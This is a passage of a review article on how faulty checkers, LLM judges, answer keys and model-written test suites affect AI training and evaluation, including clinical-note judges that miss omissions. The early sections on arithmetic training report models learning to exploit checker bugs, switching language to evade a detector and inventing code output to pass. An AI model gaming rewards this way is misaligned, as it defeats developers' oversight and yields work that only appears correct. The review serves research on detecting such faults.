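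A crude imitation of training keeps only the answers that pass and gives the next 1,000 answers the same mix. The checker passes 400 correct answers and 25 wrong ones with the feature, so the next batch has about 941 correct answers and 59 wrong ones with the feature. Accuracy rises from 50% to 94%. But every wrong answer in the new batch has the feature, so the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 100%, and *J* falls to 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2.

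After 14 rounds, most of the answers are wrong. The pass rate has risen throughout, from 42.5% to about 91%, so someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. An audit before the first round would have correctly measured a false-positive rate of 5%, but that figure would have been out of date after one round of selection.

Answers with the feature become more common relative to correct answers here because the checker rejects some correct ones. On hard problems, wrong answers can outnumber correct ones among those that pass even if the checker never rejects a correct answer. This would happen if only 5 of the 1,000 answers were correct and 25 had the feature. Real training changes the model gradually and doesn't simply copy the answers that pass, but it applies the same kind of selection.

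Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect by adding controlled errors to a checker. They had two small models compute sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always verify these answers, so the team could still measure the models' true accuracy.

Moderate random errors mostly slowed the training, as the theory predicts. Some systematic false alarms, even severe ones, had the same effect. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified.

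Training suffered more when the checker missed errors systematically. When it also accepted answers close to the right number, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Because almost every answer then passed, the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy stopped improving.

When a model was trained with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word, the effect depended on the word. With a polite opening word, the model mostly continued to reason correctly and its accuracy levelled off. With a word associated with programming, the model began to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

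The team explains the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, calculated from the true rewards, of the answers that contain the triggering feature. If those answers tend to be worse than the rest and the feature is common at the start of training, rewarding it teaches the model a bad method. A rare feature of that kind tends to disappear because the model's correct answers become dominant.

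The starting false-positive rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. The team halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the starting false-positive rate but led to worse results, especially for one of the two models. The one-sided reward probably pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

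Using a perfect checker on every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Few real tasks have a perfect checker. The faults were also planted in simple arithmetic, so the effects may differ in size in other settings.

### Looking for the faults before training

Fuzzing means testing a program with many automatically generated inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured commands that a model uses to operate other software). For each kind of task, Ray wrote one checker with deliberate bugs and one strict checker, then ran both on the same generated answers. A developer can inspect any answer that the buggy checker accepts and the strict one rejects, and decide what to fix.

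The buggy mathematics checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers (83%), and the strict one accepted none. The bugs were planted deliberately, so the 83% is not an estimate for real checkers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28. Checking for contradictory answers removed none of those 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed all of them.

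Ray also tested existing software. Math-verify, a popular open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the task required that marking. Another program accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it could not parse any of them and so never tested their content.

In all 100 trials, a search program given only the rewards from the buggy mathematics checker needed at most four attempts to find a wrong answer that passed. The program chose from a fixed pool of templates, and Ray trained no language model, so the result doesn't show how quickly a real model would find the same bug. The method also depends on its author's foresight, because the generator makes only the kinds of wrong answer programmed into it and the strict checker's own specification may have gaps.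 For example, fuzzing with contradictory answers and loose decimals would not have revealed that a judge accepts nearly empty answers.

### Keeping an audit up to date

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the harm from a checker's error depends less on its frequency than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Errors that a checker misses don't always become more common during training. In one study they review, weak code tests raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed and the missed errors did not become more frequent over 800 steps.

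Almost all the error rates in the review come from fixed sets of outputs. Gupta and Joshi treat drift during training as a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key, because the main evidence for it comes from a judge that had no key and was tested outside training. That judge recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The evidence on training is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

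They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and comparing the training reward with a trusted one. However, *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that once a model has mastered part of a task, its outputs no longer contain the failures needed to test a checker on that part. A developer who updates the checker using those outputs may make it worse at catching the old failures, and may not notice until a different model or a new set of prompts produces them again.

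In the example with 1,000 answers, the 475 ordinary wrong answers disappear after one round, so auditors could not use a later sample to test whether an updated checker still rejects them. An audit during training therefore needs both recent outputs, which contain the errors that selection has made common, and saved or planted errors of the kinds that selection has made rare.

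## Clinical notes: judges that miss what is not there

A common error in clinical notes is leaving out a fact that should be there. Unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, a missing fact is not on the page for a checker to compare with a key. An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note that the doctor will sign. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which people checked such drafts. Missing information made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors.

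Checking every draft by hand would cost too much, so companies use model judges to check notes against transcripts and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges detect missing facts. Most of the judges they tried hardly did, and the two best methods still missed well over half of the notes with an omission. The researchers did the study at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods themselves.

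### An error with no text to point at

Suppose a patient mentions that she is allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin. If the note lists penicillin instead, a judge can find the error by checking that claim against the transcript. But if the note omits the allergy, every sentence in it may be correct. The judge then has to start from the transcript, recognise that an allergy belongs in the note, and confirm that it is missing.

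FActScore counts only the facts that a text states, whereas a measure of omissions has to start from the facts in the source:

*C*(*x*) = (*u*(*f*₁) + … + *u*(*f*ₘ)) / *m* ,

where *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the facts that the note should contain and *u* is 1 for a fact that it states and 0 otherwise. To calculate this coverage score, somebody or something has to produce the list of facts.

The missing allergy is a content omission. Whether there is also a specification gap depends on the judge's instructions. If the judge is told only to check that the transcript supports everything in the note, there is a gap, because nothing requires the note to be complete. Adding "report any important information that is missing" closes the gap in general terms, but the judge still has no list of required facts and has to work them out from the transcript.

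### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler version of the task in *AbsenceBench*, one that requires no opinion about what belongs in a text. They gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes. A short program could find every deletion by comparing the two versions.

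The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on the code changes. Three of the models were also tested on finding lines from Harry Potter inserted into the documents. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems. On deletions from poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, GPT-4.1-mini 30.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick 32.8%. Some of this difference may arise because a line from Harry Potter is conspicuous in a poem.

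Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no position for the model to attend to. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker in each gap, Claude's average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader.

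Current models may do much better on this test. But judging clinical notes is harder, because the judge has no complete note to compare against and the note rewords what people said. And no one can mark the gaps for the judge without already knowing what is missing.

### Why the doctors' own notes could not serve as the answer key

To measure how many omissions a judge finds, researchers need notes with known omissions. The obvious source is a collection that pairs each consultation with a clinician's own note. Any fact in the clinician's note but not in the scribe's then counts as missing. Fox and colleagues examined two public collections: PriMock57, in which British doctors see actors playing patients, and ACI-Bench, which contains simulated American visits.

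They had a model compare 98 of the clinicians' notes with the transcripts. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. More than half of all discrepancies in PriMock57, including minor ones, were missing facts. In another case, a doctor's tentative remark about "a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. An evaluator using such a note as its answer key could not detect that a scribe had omitted a fact if the clinician had omitted it too.

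The 100% figure depends on a strict standard that one model applied, and the PriMock57 notes are brief by design. A good doctor leaves out a lot of what a patient says. But even if many of the discrepancies are harmless, the notes are too incomplete to show whether a scribe has left out something important.

The researchers therefore built their own key from the transcripts:

1. Claude Opus 5 listed the facts that a complete note should contain, using only the transcript. Other model calls checked that the transcript supported each fact and that the fact was important enough to include.
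2. A model corrected the clinician's note against this fact sheet to produce a clean note.
3. For each fact chosen for deletion, a model located every place where the clean note stated it. The researchers then removed the fact from all of those places, or from the main one only.
4. Two models from different developers checked the result, and the researchers discarded any pair that failed.

The researchers tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had a list of facts. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the fact sheets that passed the checks.

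Deleting a fact completely was harder than expected. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts at complete removal failed the final check, usually because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main results use 112 clean notes and 495 of the pairs, 293 of which have omissions.

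### Ranking two notes and judging one

Fox and colleagues first measured whether a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin. They call this paired discrimination:

*D* = P(flawed scores lower) + ½ P(the scores are equal) .

A judge gets a *D* of 0.5 if it scores at random or gives every note the same score. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its *D* was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

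In practice, the judge has no clean twin to compare a note with. It has to flag or pass each note on its own, using the same threshold for every consultation. Suppose one clean note scores 8 and its flawed twin 7, while another clean note scores 10 and its flawed twin 9. The judge ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold that flags the 9 also flags the clean 8. Performance on single notes therefore depends on both the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean notes it flags.

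The team tested eight judge designs that combined three choices. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note or also whether the note was complete, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and ran either once or eight times. All eight used GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, to reflect the cost of checking notes in bulk.

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The design with the best discrimination flagged 8.3% of single notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

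### Changes that mostly moved the threshold

The simplest of the eight designs, a judge that checked only for support in the transcript, flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the clean notes. Closing the specification gap by adding a question about missing information to the prompt raised those rates to 40.3% and 31.8%. The judge flagged many more notes but was only slightly better at telling which ones had omissions. *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), the measure used in the analysis of training rewards, rose only from about 0.01 to 0.09.

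Asking for a score lowered both rates, and averaging eight runs slightly improved paired discrimination. Neither produced usable detection, which the researchers define as a detection rate clearly above a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

Rewording one instruction worked somewhat better. The judge that Composo used for its own customers had been instructed that omissions are not errors, and it flagged 16.4% of the notes that had an omission. Deleting that instruction lowered the share to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%, with the false-alarm rate unchanged at 12.1%. So this judge needed an explicit instruction to look for omissions, though even with one it missed about three quarters of the affected notes.

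The team also used GEPA, a program that has a language model read a judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt. In the main campaign, the best rewritten prompts did not significantly improve the judges' performance on consultations that GEPA had not used. An earlier campaign produced a prompt that flagged 9.1% of the clean notes during development but 21.9% in the main benchmark. That prompt became useful only when the team later ran it with reasoning turned on.

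The result also depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones when given the plain prompt that asks for a score and covers missing information. It still ranked pairs with added or altered facts far better (0.96) than pairs with omissions (0.68). Both models therefore had difficulty with omissions, but only GPT-5.4 failed almost totally on single notes. Gemini's endpoint doesn't allow its reasoning to be turned off entirely, which may explain part of the difference.

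### Listing the facts before checking them

The fact sheets suggest another approach, in which the evaluator lists facts and looks for each one in the note. Each question is then specific, such as "Does this note record the clindamycin allergy?"

The team built a pipeline that does this in separate steps. Claude Opus 5 extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note. GPT-5.5 removes weak or repeated facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. GPT-5.4 then checks whether the note contains each fact, and GPT-5.5 rechecks those marked absent. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes.

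The final rule matters as much as the list. With about 38 facts, one omission lowers the coverage score by about 2.6 percentage points, which is easily lost among other differences between notes. On a held-out part of the benchmark, a threshold on coverage caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate and the same verdicts on the individual facts. The researchers devised the rule after seeing those verdicts, but it caught slightly more on the rest of the benchmark, 27.8%.

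The other method is the prompt from the earlier GEPA campaign, which instructs a judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them within a single response. With reasoning turned on, the judge gave nearly every clean note a perfect 10, so the team flagged any note that scored lower. A majority vote over three runs flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean notes. Each run costs about $0.05, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline. However, it produces only a low score for a flagged note, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

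The pipeline seems to do better than an ordinary judge partly because it must give a verdict on every fact. On the held-out pairs, an ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570 for omissions. Adding the pipeline's list of facts to the judge's prompt raised this to 0.634, turning on reasoning instead raised it to 0.670, and doing both raised it to 0.699. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact but no severity grades, reached 0.786.

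The result may be circular, because the pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them and uses the same model to list the facts. In response, the researchers point to a cruder checker with different prompts, in which GPT-5.4 listed the facts. It reached 0.817 on the omission pairs in the main benchmark, so the advantage doesn't depend on sharing a model with the benchmark. But that checker listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, since hardly any note contains every fact. An evaluator has to decide which facts a note requires as well as identify which are missing.

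The case for the single prompt is weaker. A plain prompt with the same reasoning setting had almost identical paired discrimination (0.670 and 0.669), and the team didn't test whether it would also give clean notes a perfect 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro did give clean notes a 10 with the plain prompt, and flagging everything below 10 caught 44.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. Listing the facts may therefore matter less to this method's success than the choice of model, the reasoning and the threshold.

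The pipeline's coverage score is weak at detecting added or altered facts, because an invented fact doesn't lower coverage. Its paired discrimination for these errors was only 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt. A company that used the pipeline would need another judge to look for false statements.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods miss nearly all omissions in which the main statement of a fact is gone but the note still mentions the fact elsewhere. For example, the examination section may lack a finding that the diagnosis still refers to. The benchmark has 57 such omissions. The pipeline flagged none of those notes, and the single prompt flagged 4 (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

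It is debatable whether these should count as missed errors. The judge is right to pass the note if the fact only has to appear somewhere in it, but the note is faulty if the examination section has to be complete because another doctor may read only that section. In 55 of the 61 cases of this kind in the full set, the surviving statement was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, which would add the stricter requirement to the specification.

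### The same judges on real notes

Planted omissions are cleaner than natural ones, so the team also tested the judges on notes by commercial scribes. The notes came from a companion study. *One note in three* (2026) ran three scribes on the same 142 consultations. Fox and colleagues report that 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one failure that a panel of models verified. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

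The test used all 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 notes in which the study had found no failure. The thresholds were the same as on the benchmark.

| Judge | Benchmark: notes with an omission flagged | Benchmark: clean notes flagged | Real: notes with an omission flagged | Real: notes without a known failure flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
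| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three judges flagged more notes, both with and without a known failure, in the real set than in the benchmark. The pipeline found 2.0 absent facts per real note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark, because the real notes were less complete throughout. Only 56% of the real notes without a known failure got a perfect 10 from the single prompt, so flagging every note that scored lower no longer worked.

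The higher detection rates are hard to interpret. The 87 notes had 284 verified failures in total, so a judge that gives only a score may have flagged a note for something other than the omission. The pipeline lists specific facts, and in 34 of the 45 notes it flagged, at least one listed fact matched an omission the panel had verified. A program matched them by comparing words, so this figure is approximate.

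The false-alarm rates are probably too high, because some of the 174 notes may have omissions that the companion study missed. The share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the reviewing models' instructions.

The team then looked for a better threshold for the single prompt. When the judge flagged only notes that scored below 8, it flagged 32.2% of those with an omission and 5.2% of the others. About 15% of the notes in the companion study had a verified omission. If all these rates held for 1,000 similar notes, the judge would flag about 50 of the 154 with an omission and 44 of the other 846. These results somewhat overstate the judge's accuracy because the team chose the threshold using the same notes. A hospital might also need a different threshold for each scribe, since the original threshold flagged between 30% and 71% of the notes without a known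 failure, depending on the scribe.

### What doctors catch, and what a doctor checked

Human reviewers also miss many omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. If the same is true of clinical notes, then model judges, unlike physicians, find omissions much harder to catch than other errors. But reviewing messages is a different task, and nobody has measured how many of the benchmark's omissions a doctor would find.

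The human checks on the benchmark are limited. A physician co-author who designed the test materials reviewed 70 items in 58 minutes. Ten were notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which judge had given which verdict, the physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. In six of them, the pipeline had named the fact that the researchers had deleted, so the agreement mainly confirms that the deletion worked.

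In a second session, the same physician graded ten facts whose absence had triggered the pipeline's rule. The pipeline had graded all ten critical, but the physician agreed on one at first and on six after seeing the model's reasons. All ten seemed important enough to belong in the note, so the flags were useful even when "critical" overstated a fact's importance.

A clinician from outside the team graded 12 failures from the companion study on the same scale and gave 9 of them the same grade as the models. This checks only the scale, and no independent clinician has judged whether the benchmark's planted omissions would be unacceptable in a good note.

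## Answer keys and test suites written by models

People wrote most of the specifications discussed so far, but developers now also ask language models to write the tests, answer key or rubric from a description of the task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this. Models recognised an acceptable answer much more reliably than they listed all the acceptable ones, and most of the test suites they wrote rejected correct programs.

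An output has to pass every test in a suite, so a missing test is a specification gap and leads to missed errors. A missing entry in an answer key leads to false alarms instead, because an answer only has to match one entry. Chen and colleagues mostly measured specifications that were too strict, but their argument about why reviewers overlook missing entries also applies to missing tests.

### Judging one word and listing them all

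Suppose the task is to find the words with a double letter among *letter*, *window*, *summer*, *pencil*, *coffee*, *garden*, *button* and *ribbon*. Five words qualify. A researcher can ask a model about each word separately or ask it to list all the words that qualify. Either way, the model produces a set *A* of accepted words, which the researcher compares with the set *R* of words that really qualify:

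F1 = 2 |*A* ∩ *R*| / (|*A*| + |*R*|),

where the bars stand for the number of words in a set. If the model lists *letter*, *coffee* and *window*, two of its three words are right, and its F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.5. If it answers eight separate questions and says yes to *letter*, *summer*, *coffee*, *button* and *pencil*, its F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8.

The real test had 240 lists of 15 words, each with one of four rules, such as "ends in s". Another test used lists of whole numbers and rules such as "is even". A program computed the correct sets, so they were not open to dispute. The table gives the F1 scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models (3B means three billion parameters).

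| Model size | Words: judging | Words: listing | Numbers: judging | Numbers: listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.936 | 0.660 |
| 7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| 14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.978 | 0.760 |
| 72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | 1.000 | 0.787 |

Listing improved with size but never caught up. On words, the gap was 0.34 for the smallest model and 0.29 for the largest.

Part of the gap came from the answer format. In a separate test, 42% of the words the 3B model listed were not among the 15 it had been given. In another, the 72B model wrote yes or no beside every word in a single response and scored 0.714, almost the same as its 0.718 on separate questions scored the same way. Checking every candidate in writing removed nearly all of the difficulty for that model, but this requires a finite list of candidates.

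A third test had no such list. Models had to find every English word with a given meaning, with WordNet, a dictionary database, as the standard. The 72B model had an F1 of 0.786 for judging and 0.191 for listing. WordNet lacks many real synonyms, so the test counts some good answers as wrong and exaggerates the gap. The share of WordNet's own words that the models listed is a safer measure, and it rose from 23% for the 3B model to 58% for the 72B model.

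Newer models have a similar problem with facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions with more than one documented answer. The strongest models nearly always recalled at least one answer, but the best open model with over a trillion parameters gave every documented answer only 52% of the time.

### Test suites that reject correct programs

The fourth test used 164 problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions with strict tests. Two Qwen models wrote 2,464 solutions, of which 1,560 passed the benchmark's tests and 904 failed. Each model under study then judged these solutions and separately wrote a test suite for each problem from its description.

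The test suites written by the four Qwen models rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. A suite that rejects every program also catches every error, so a high rejection rate alone is weak evidence that a suite works. When the same models judged the programs themselves, their F1 was 0.74 to 0.90, compared with 0.31 to 0.59 for their suites. Two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning turned off, wrote suites that accepted 36% and 44% of the correct programs.

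Chen and colleagues examined 164 suites by the 14B model. Of these, 34 accepted the benchmark's own reference solution, 15 crashed, and 115 ran normally but rejected it because a test had the wrong expected result. For example, one problem is to write a function that separates groups of parentheses, and its description does not mention malformed input. The model's suite required the function to raise an error on such input, which the reference solution does not do. The suite therefore added a requirement that the task does not have, which is the reverse of a specification gap.

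More often, the model wrote a reasonable input but the wrong expected output. *Nexus* (2025) found the same in a small study of GPT-4.1-nano, where about 80% or more of the wrong tests had a wrong expected output rather than a bad input. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 114 programming-contest tasks. On inputs where three accepted programs agreed, one model predicted the right output 28% of the time and the other 50%.

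### Stating the rule, or reasoning through the list

Models did far better when they wrote code to apply the rule than when they listed the words themselves. Chen and colleagues asked three of the Qwen models to write a short Python function that applied the same rule to each word, then ran each function over the list. The F1 scores were 0.999, 0.978 and 0.999. The 3B model, which had scored 0.259 when listing the words, could therefore express the rule almost perfectly.

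However, the prompt already contained the rule, so the model only had to translate it into code. A test writer usually has to work out the correct behaviour from a description and a few examples, and there is no short rule for synonyms.

Letting a model reason step by step before answering helped in the same situation. On the word lists, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.673 to 0.976 and Opus 4.8's from 0.881 to 0.964. On a sample of 80 programming problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Opus's test suites accepted from 49% to 79%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 39% to 32%, which could be chance. *Blind Men and the Elephant* also found that reasoning helped some models give complete answers but not others.

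Answer keys and test suites written by models work well when somebody has stated a compact rule. A model could easily turn a shop's rule that "the refund period is 30 days" into a program that checks emails, but not if the shop forgot to mention it.

### Why a missing entry is hard to review

One synonym question asked for words meaning "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies". WordNet lists *archetype*, *original* and *pilot*. The 14B model's key had the first two but lacked *pilot*, and it added *specimen*, *copy* and several others. It also had *prototype*, which is wrong according to WordNet but which many people would accept. A reviewer can challenge *specimen* by asking whether it fits, but has to think of *pilot* to notice that it is missing.

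Chen and colleagues make this argument with a hypothetical reviewer who can ask an infallible judge about any word, but has to name the word first. Suppose two sets of acceptable answers are identical except that only one contains *pilot*. Unless the reviewer names *pilot*, the judge's answers are the same for both sets, so the reviewer can't tell whether the key is complete. Being told that the set has three members would show that one was missing, but not which.

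The argument applies to people as much as to models. Reviewers who have not checked every candidate can't rule out a missing entry, but they may still find one, and how often they do is an empirical question.

The team prepared 240 synonym keys in three versions. One was complete, one had two wrong words added, and one had two correct words deleted. Models reviewing the keys could add or remove words. The 7B and 14B models removed 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. The 72B model restored 37.5%, but it also added an average of 5.5 words to keys that were already complete, compared with about one for the smaller models.

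The team then tested GPT-5.1 on the word lists, with all 15 candidates visible. It caught 94% of the planted wrong words and restored 64% of the deleted ones. But it also removed something from 64% of the complete keys and added something to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for deleted ones, and the 9 is not clearly above zero. On synonyms, the corresponding figures were 20 and −27.

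This correction is crude because it counts any added word as a false alarm but only the deleted word as a success, so a reviewer that guesses at random would get a negative score. The corrected figures are therefore better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

Missing material is also hard to catch in review in other settings, including the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues studied. Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse in tests on deleted lines when a smaller share of the lines was missing. An answer key that lacks only one or two entries may therefore be especially hard to complete.

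If reviewers mostly delete entries, repeated review will make an answer key more accurate but no more complete. In the example with double letters, deleting *window* from the model's list raises the share of correct entries from two thirds to 100%, but the list still contains only two of the five words that qualify.

Chen and colleagues report that in a school-assessment system they operated, a commercial model grader attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong entries. This is weak evidence of errors in the key, because the grader repeated only 25% of its failing verdicts on such questions when it ran again.

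### A model that checks its own key

The team had predicted that a model could use its better judgement to repair its own answer key. The model wrote ten lists for each question, pooled them, and kept the entries it judged acceptable.

The prediction was wrong. F1 fell at three of the four model sizes and rose only from 0.192 to 0.207 at the fourth. The ten lists together contained at most 55% of the acceptable answers, and the model was poor at judging the borderline entries it had suggested.

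### The cost of training on a model-written key

Chen and colleagues also used a model-written key as a training reward. They trained a Qwen2.5-3B model with GRPO in pairs of runs that differed only in the key. In each pair, one run used a reference key and the other used a key written by the 14B model.

The cleaner comparison used whole numbers up to 100. For example, the model might have to give a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or by 5. The model-written key contained about 93% of the correct numbers, and 99% of its entries were right. On rules left out of training, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 97.2% with the reference key and to 95.3% with the model-written one. The reference key did better in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 1.9 percentage points, though in one pair the difference was only 0.1.

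On synonyms, the model trained on the model-written key scored 72.6%, 18.5 points below the 91.1% scored by the model trained on WordNet. The model-written key was much worse here, containing only 51% of WordNet's words. But both models were scored against WordNet, which favoured the model trained on it. If many of the other model's answers were good synonyms that WordNet lacks, the real gap was smaller.

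Wrong entries appear to have done more damage than missing ones. After training on the model-written synonym key, 18% of rewarded answers were wrong by WordNet's standard, while about 12% of correct answers went unrewarded. A model needs only one accepted word for each question, so it can earn the reward without the words missing from the key. This result fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

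The team had also predicted that training on the model-written key would make the model stop giving correct answers that the key lacked, and would narrow its range of correct answers. Neither happened in these fairly short runs, though longer runs might give different results.

In code, tests that reject correct programs can do more harm. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that training on such tests, or on tests too weak to reject wrong programs, could make a model stop improving early or cause training to collapse.

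### Discarding suites that reject a correct program

A suite that rejects a correct program must contain a faulty test, so a simple precaution is to run each suite on one known correct program and discard any suite that rejects it. For the four Qwen models, this reduced the share of correct programs rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%. Using two or three known correct programs gave no clear improvement over using one.

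The drawback is that only 20% to 39% of the suites survived. For a weaker model, Mistral-7B, 5% survived, and a quarter of those accepted every program they ran.

This check detects invented requirements but not missing ones. A suite that lacks a necessary test still accepts every correct program, so it survives the check, as would an empty suite. The surviving Qwen suites accepted 8% to 17% of the wrong programs. To find a gap, a developer needs a wrong program that violates the missing requirement. A developer who doesn't know what is missing can't write one on purpose, though a large and varied collection of wrong programs may contain one.

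### Repairing the expected values

Many of the discarded suites are worth saving. Suppose the online shop needs a function that calculates the last day a customer can return an item. A model writes a test with April 1 as the expected answer for an item bought on March 1. A correct program with the 30-day period outputs March 31, so the repair keeps the test but changes April 1 to March 31.

In a set of test suites written by the 14B model, repair raised the share that accepted the reference solution from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught 95% of the wrong programs, so the model had chosen good inputs but was bad at computing the expected outputs. For Mistral-7B, repair increased the number of usable suites more than tenfold. *Code-A1* (2026) uses the same kind of repair while training one model to write code and another to write tests.

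Most of the test suites that repair could not fix required an error that the problem's description never mentions. A test that requires an error has no expected value to replace.

Repaired suites rejected 4% to 6% of the correct programs in the main collection, all written by Qwen models. Of the correct programs written by three other model families, the 14B model's suites rejected 7.5% and Mistral's rejected as many as 16%. The suites probably still depend on incidental features of one way of writing the code.

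### When the reference program misleads

If the shop's program wrongly allowed only 14 days, the repair would put the wrong date into the test. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied this danger in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They planted small faults in 145 past code changes from three Python projects and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code.

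Between 8% and 17% of the new tests enforced the planted fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it, and the usual tools would have discarded even those, because they keep only tests that the current code passes. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so. The rates for real bugs may differ.

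Even with a correct reference program, a test can reject correct solutions if it uses an input that the task does not allow. If a task specifies a positive number and the test supplies zero, correct programs may return different outputs, and the test will reject those that differ from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated suites that rejected correct programs in this way.

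Liang and colleagues measured how much this can distort an evaluation. They compared a simple way of generating tests with one that also automatically varied the inputs. When a single accepted program supplied the expected outputs, the variations seemed to catch 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points more of the wrong programs for the two models. After the team removed tests on which other accepted programs failed or disagreed, the gain fell to about 2 points for each model.

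Two doctoral students examined 300 of the inputs on which accepted programs disagreed and jointly judged about 94% invalid and 4% valid. Comparing several accepted programs is therefore a good way to find invalid inputs, though it also discards a few valid ones. The method resembles Weyuker's pseudo-oracle and has the same weakness.

Often there is no known correct program to check generated tests against, because writing one is the task. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a method that instead checks the tests against several candidate programs and keeps the tests with enough agreement. The method raised the share of valid tests by up to 39%. But the tests and the programs come from the same description, so both may omit what it omits.

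## Rubrics that lack a criterion or a rule for trade-offs

Developers also ask models to write rubrics, which can have gaps just as tests and answer keys do. A rubric may lack a criterion, or it may have every criterion it needs but no rule for weighing them, so the judge has no guidance when one response is more thorough and the other is shorter. If a verdict has the form *g*(*c*₁(*x*), …, *c*ₖ(*x*)), as in the inheritance argument, the first kind of rubric lacks a *c* and the second lacks *g*.

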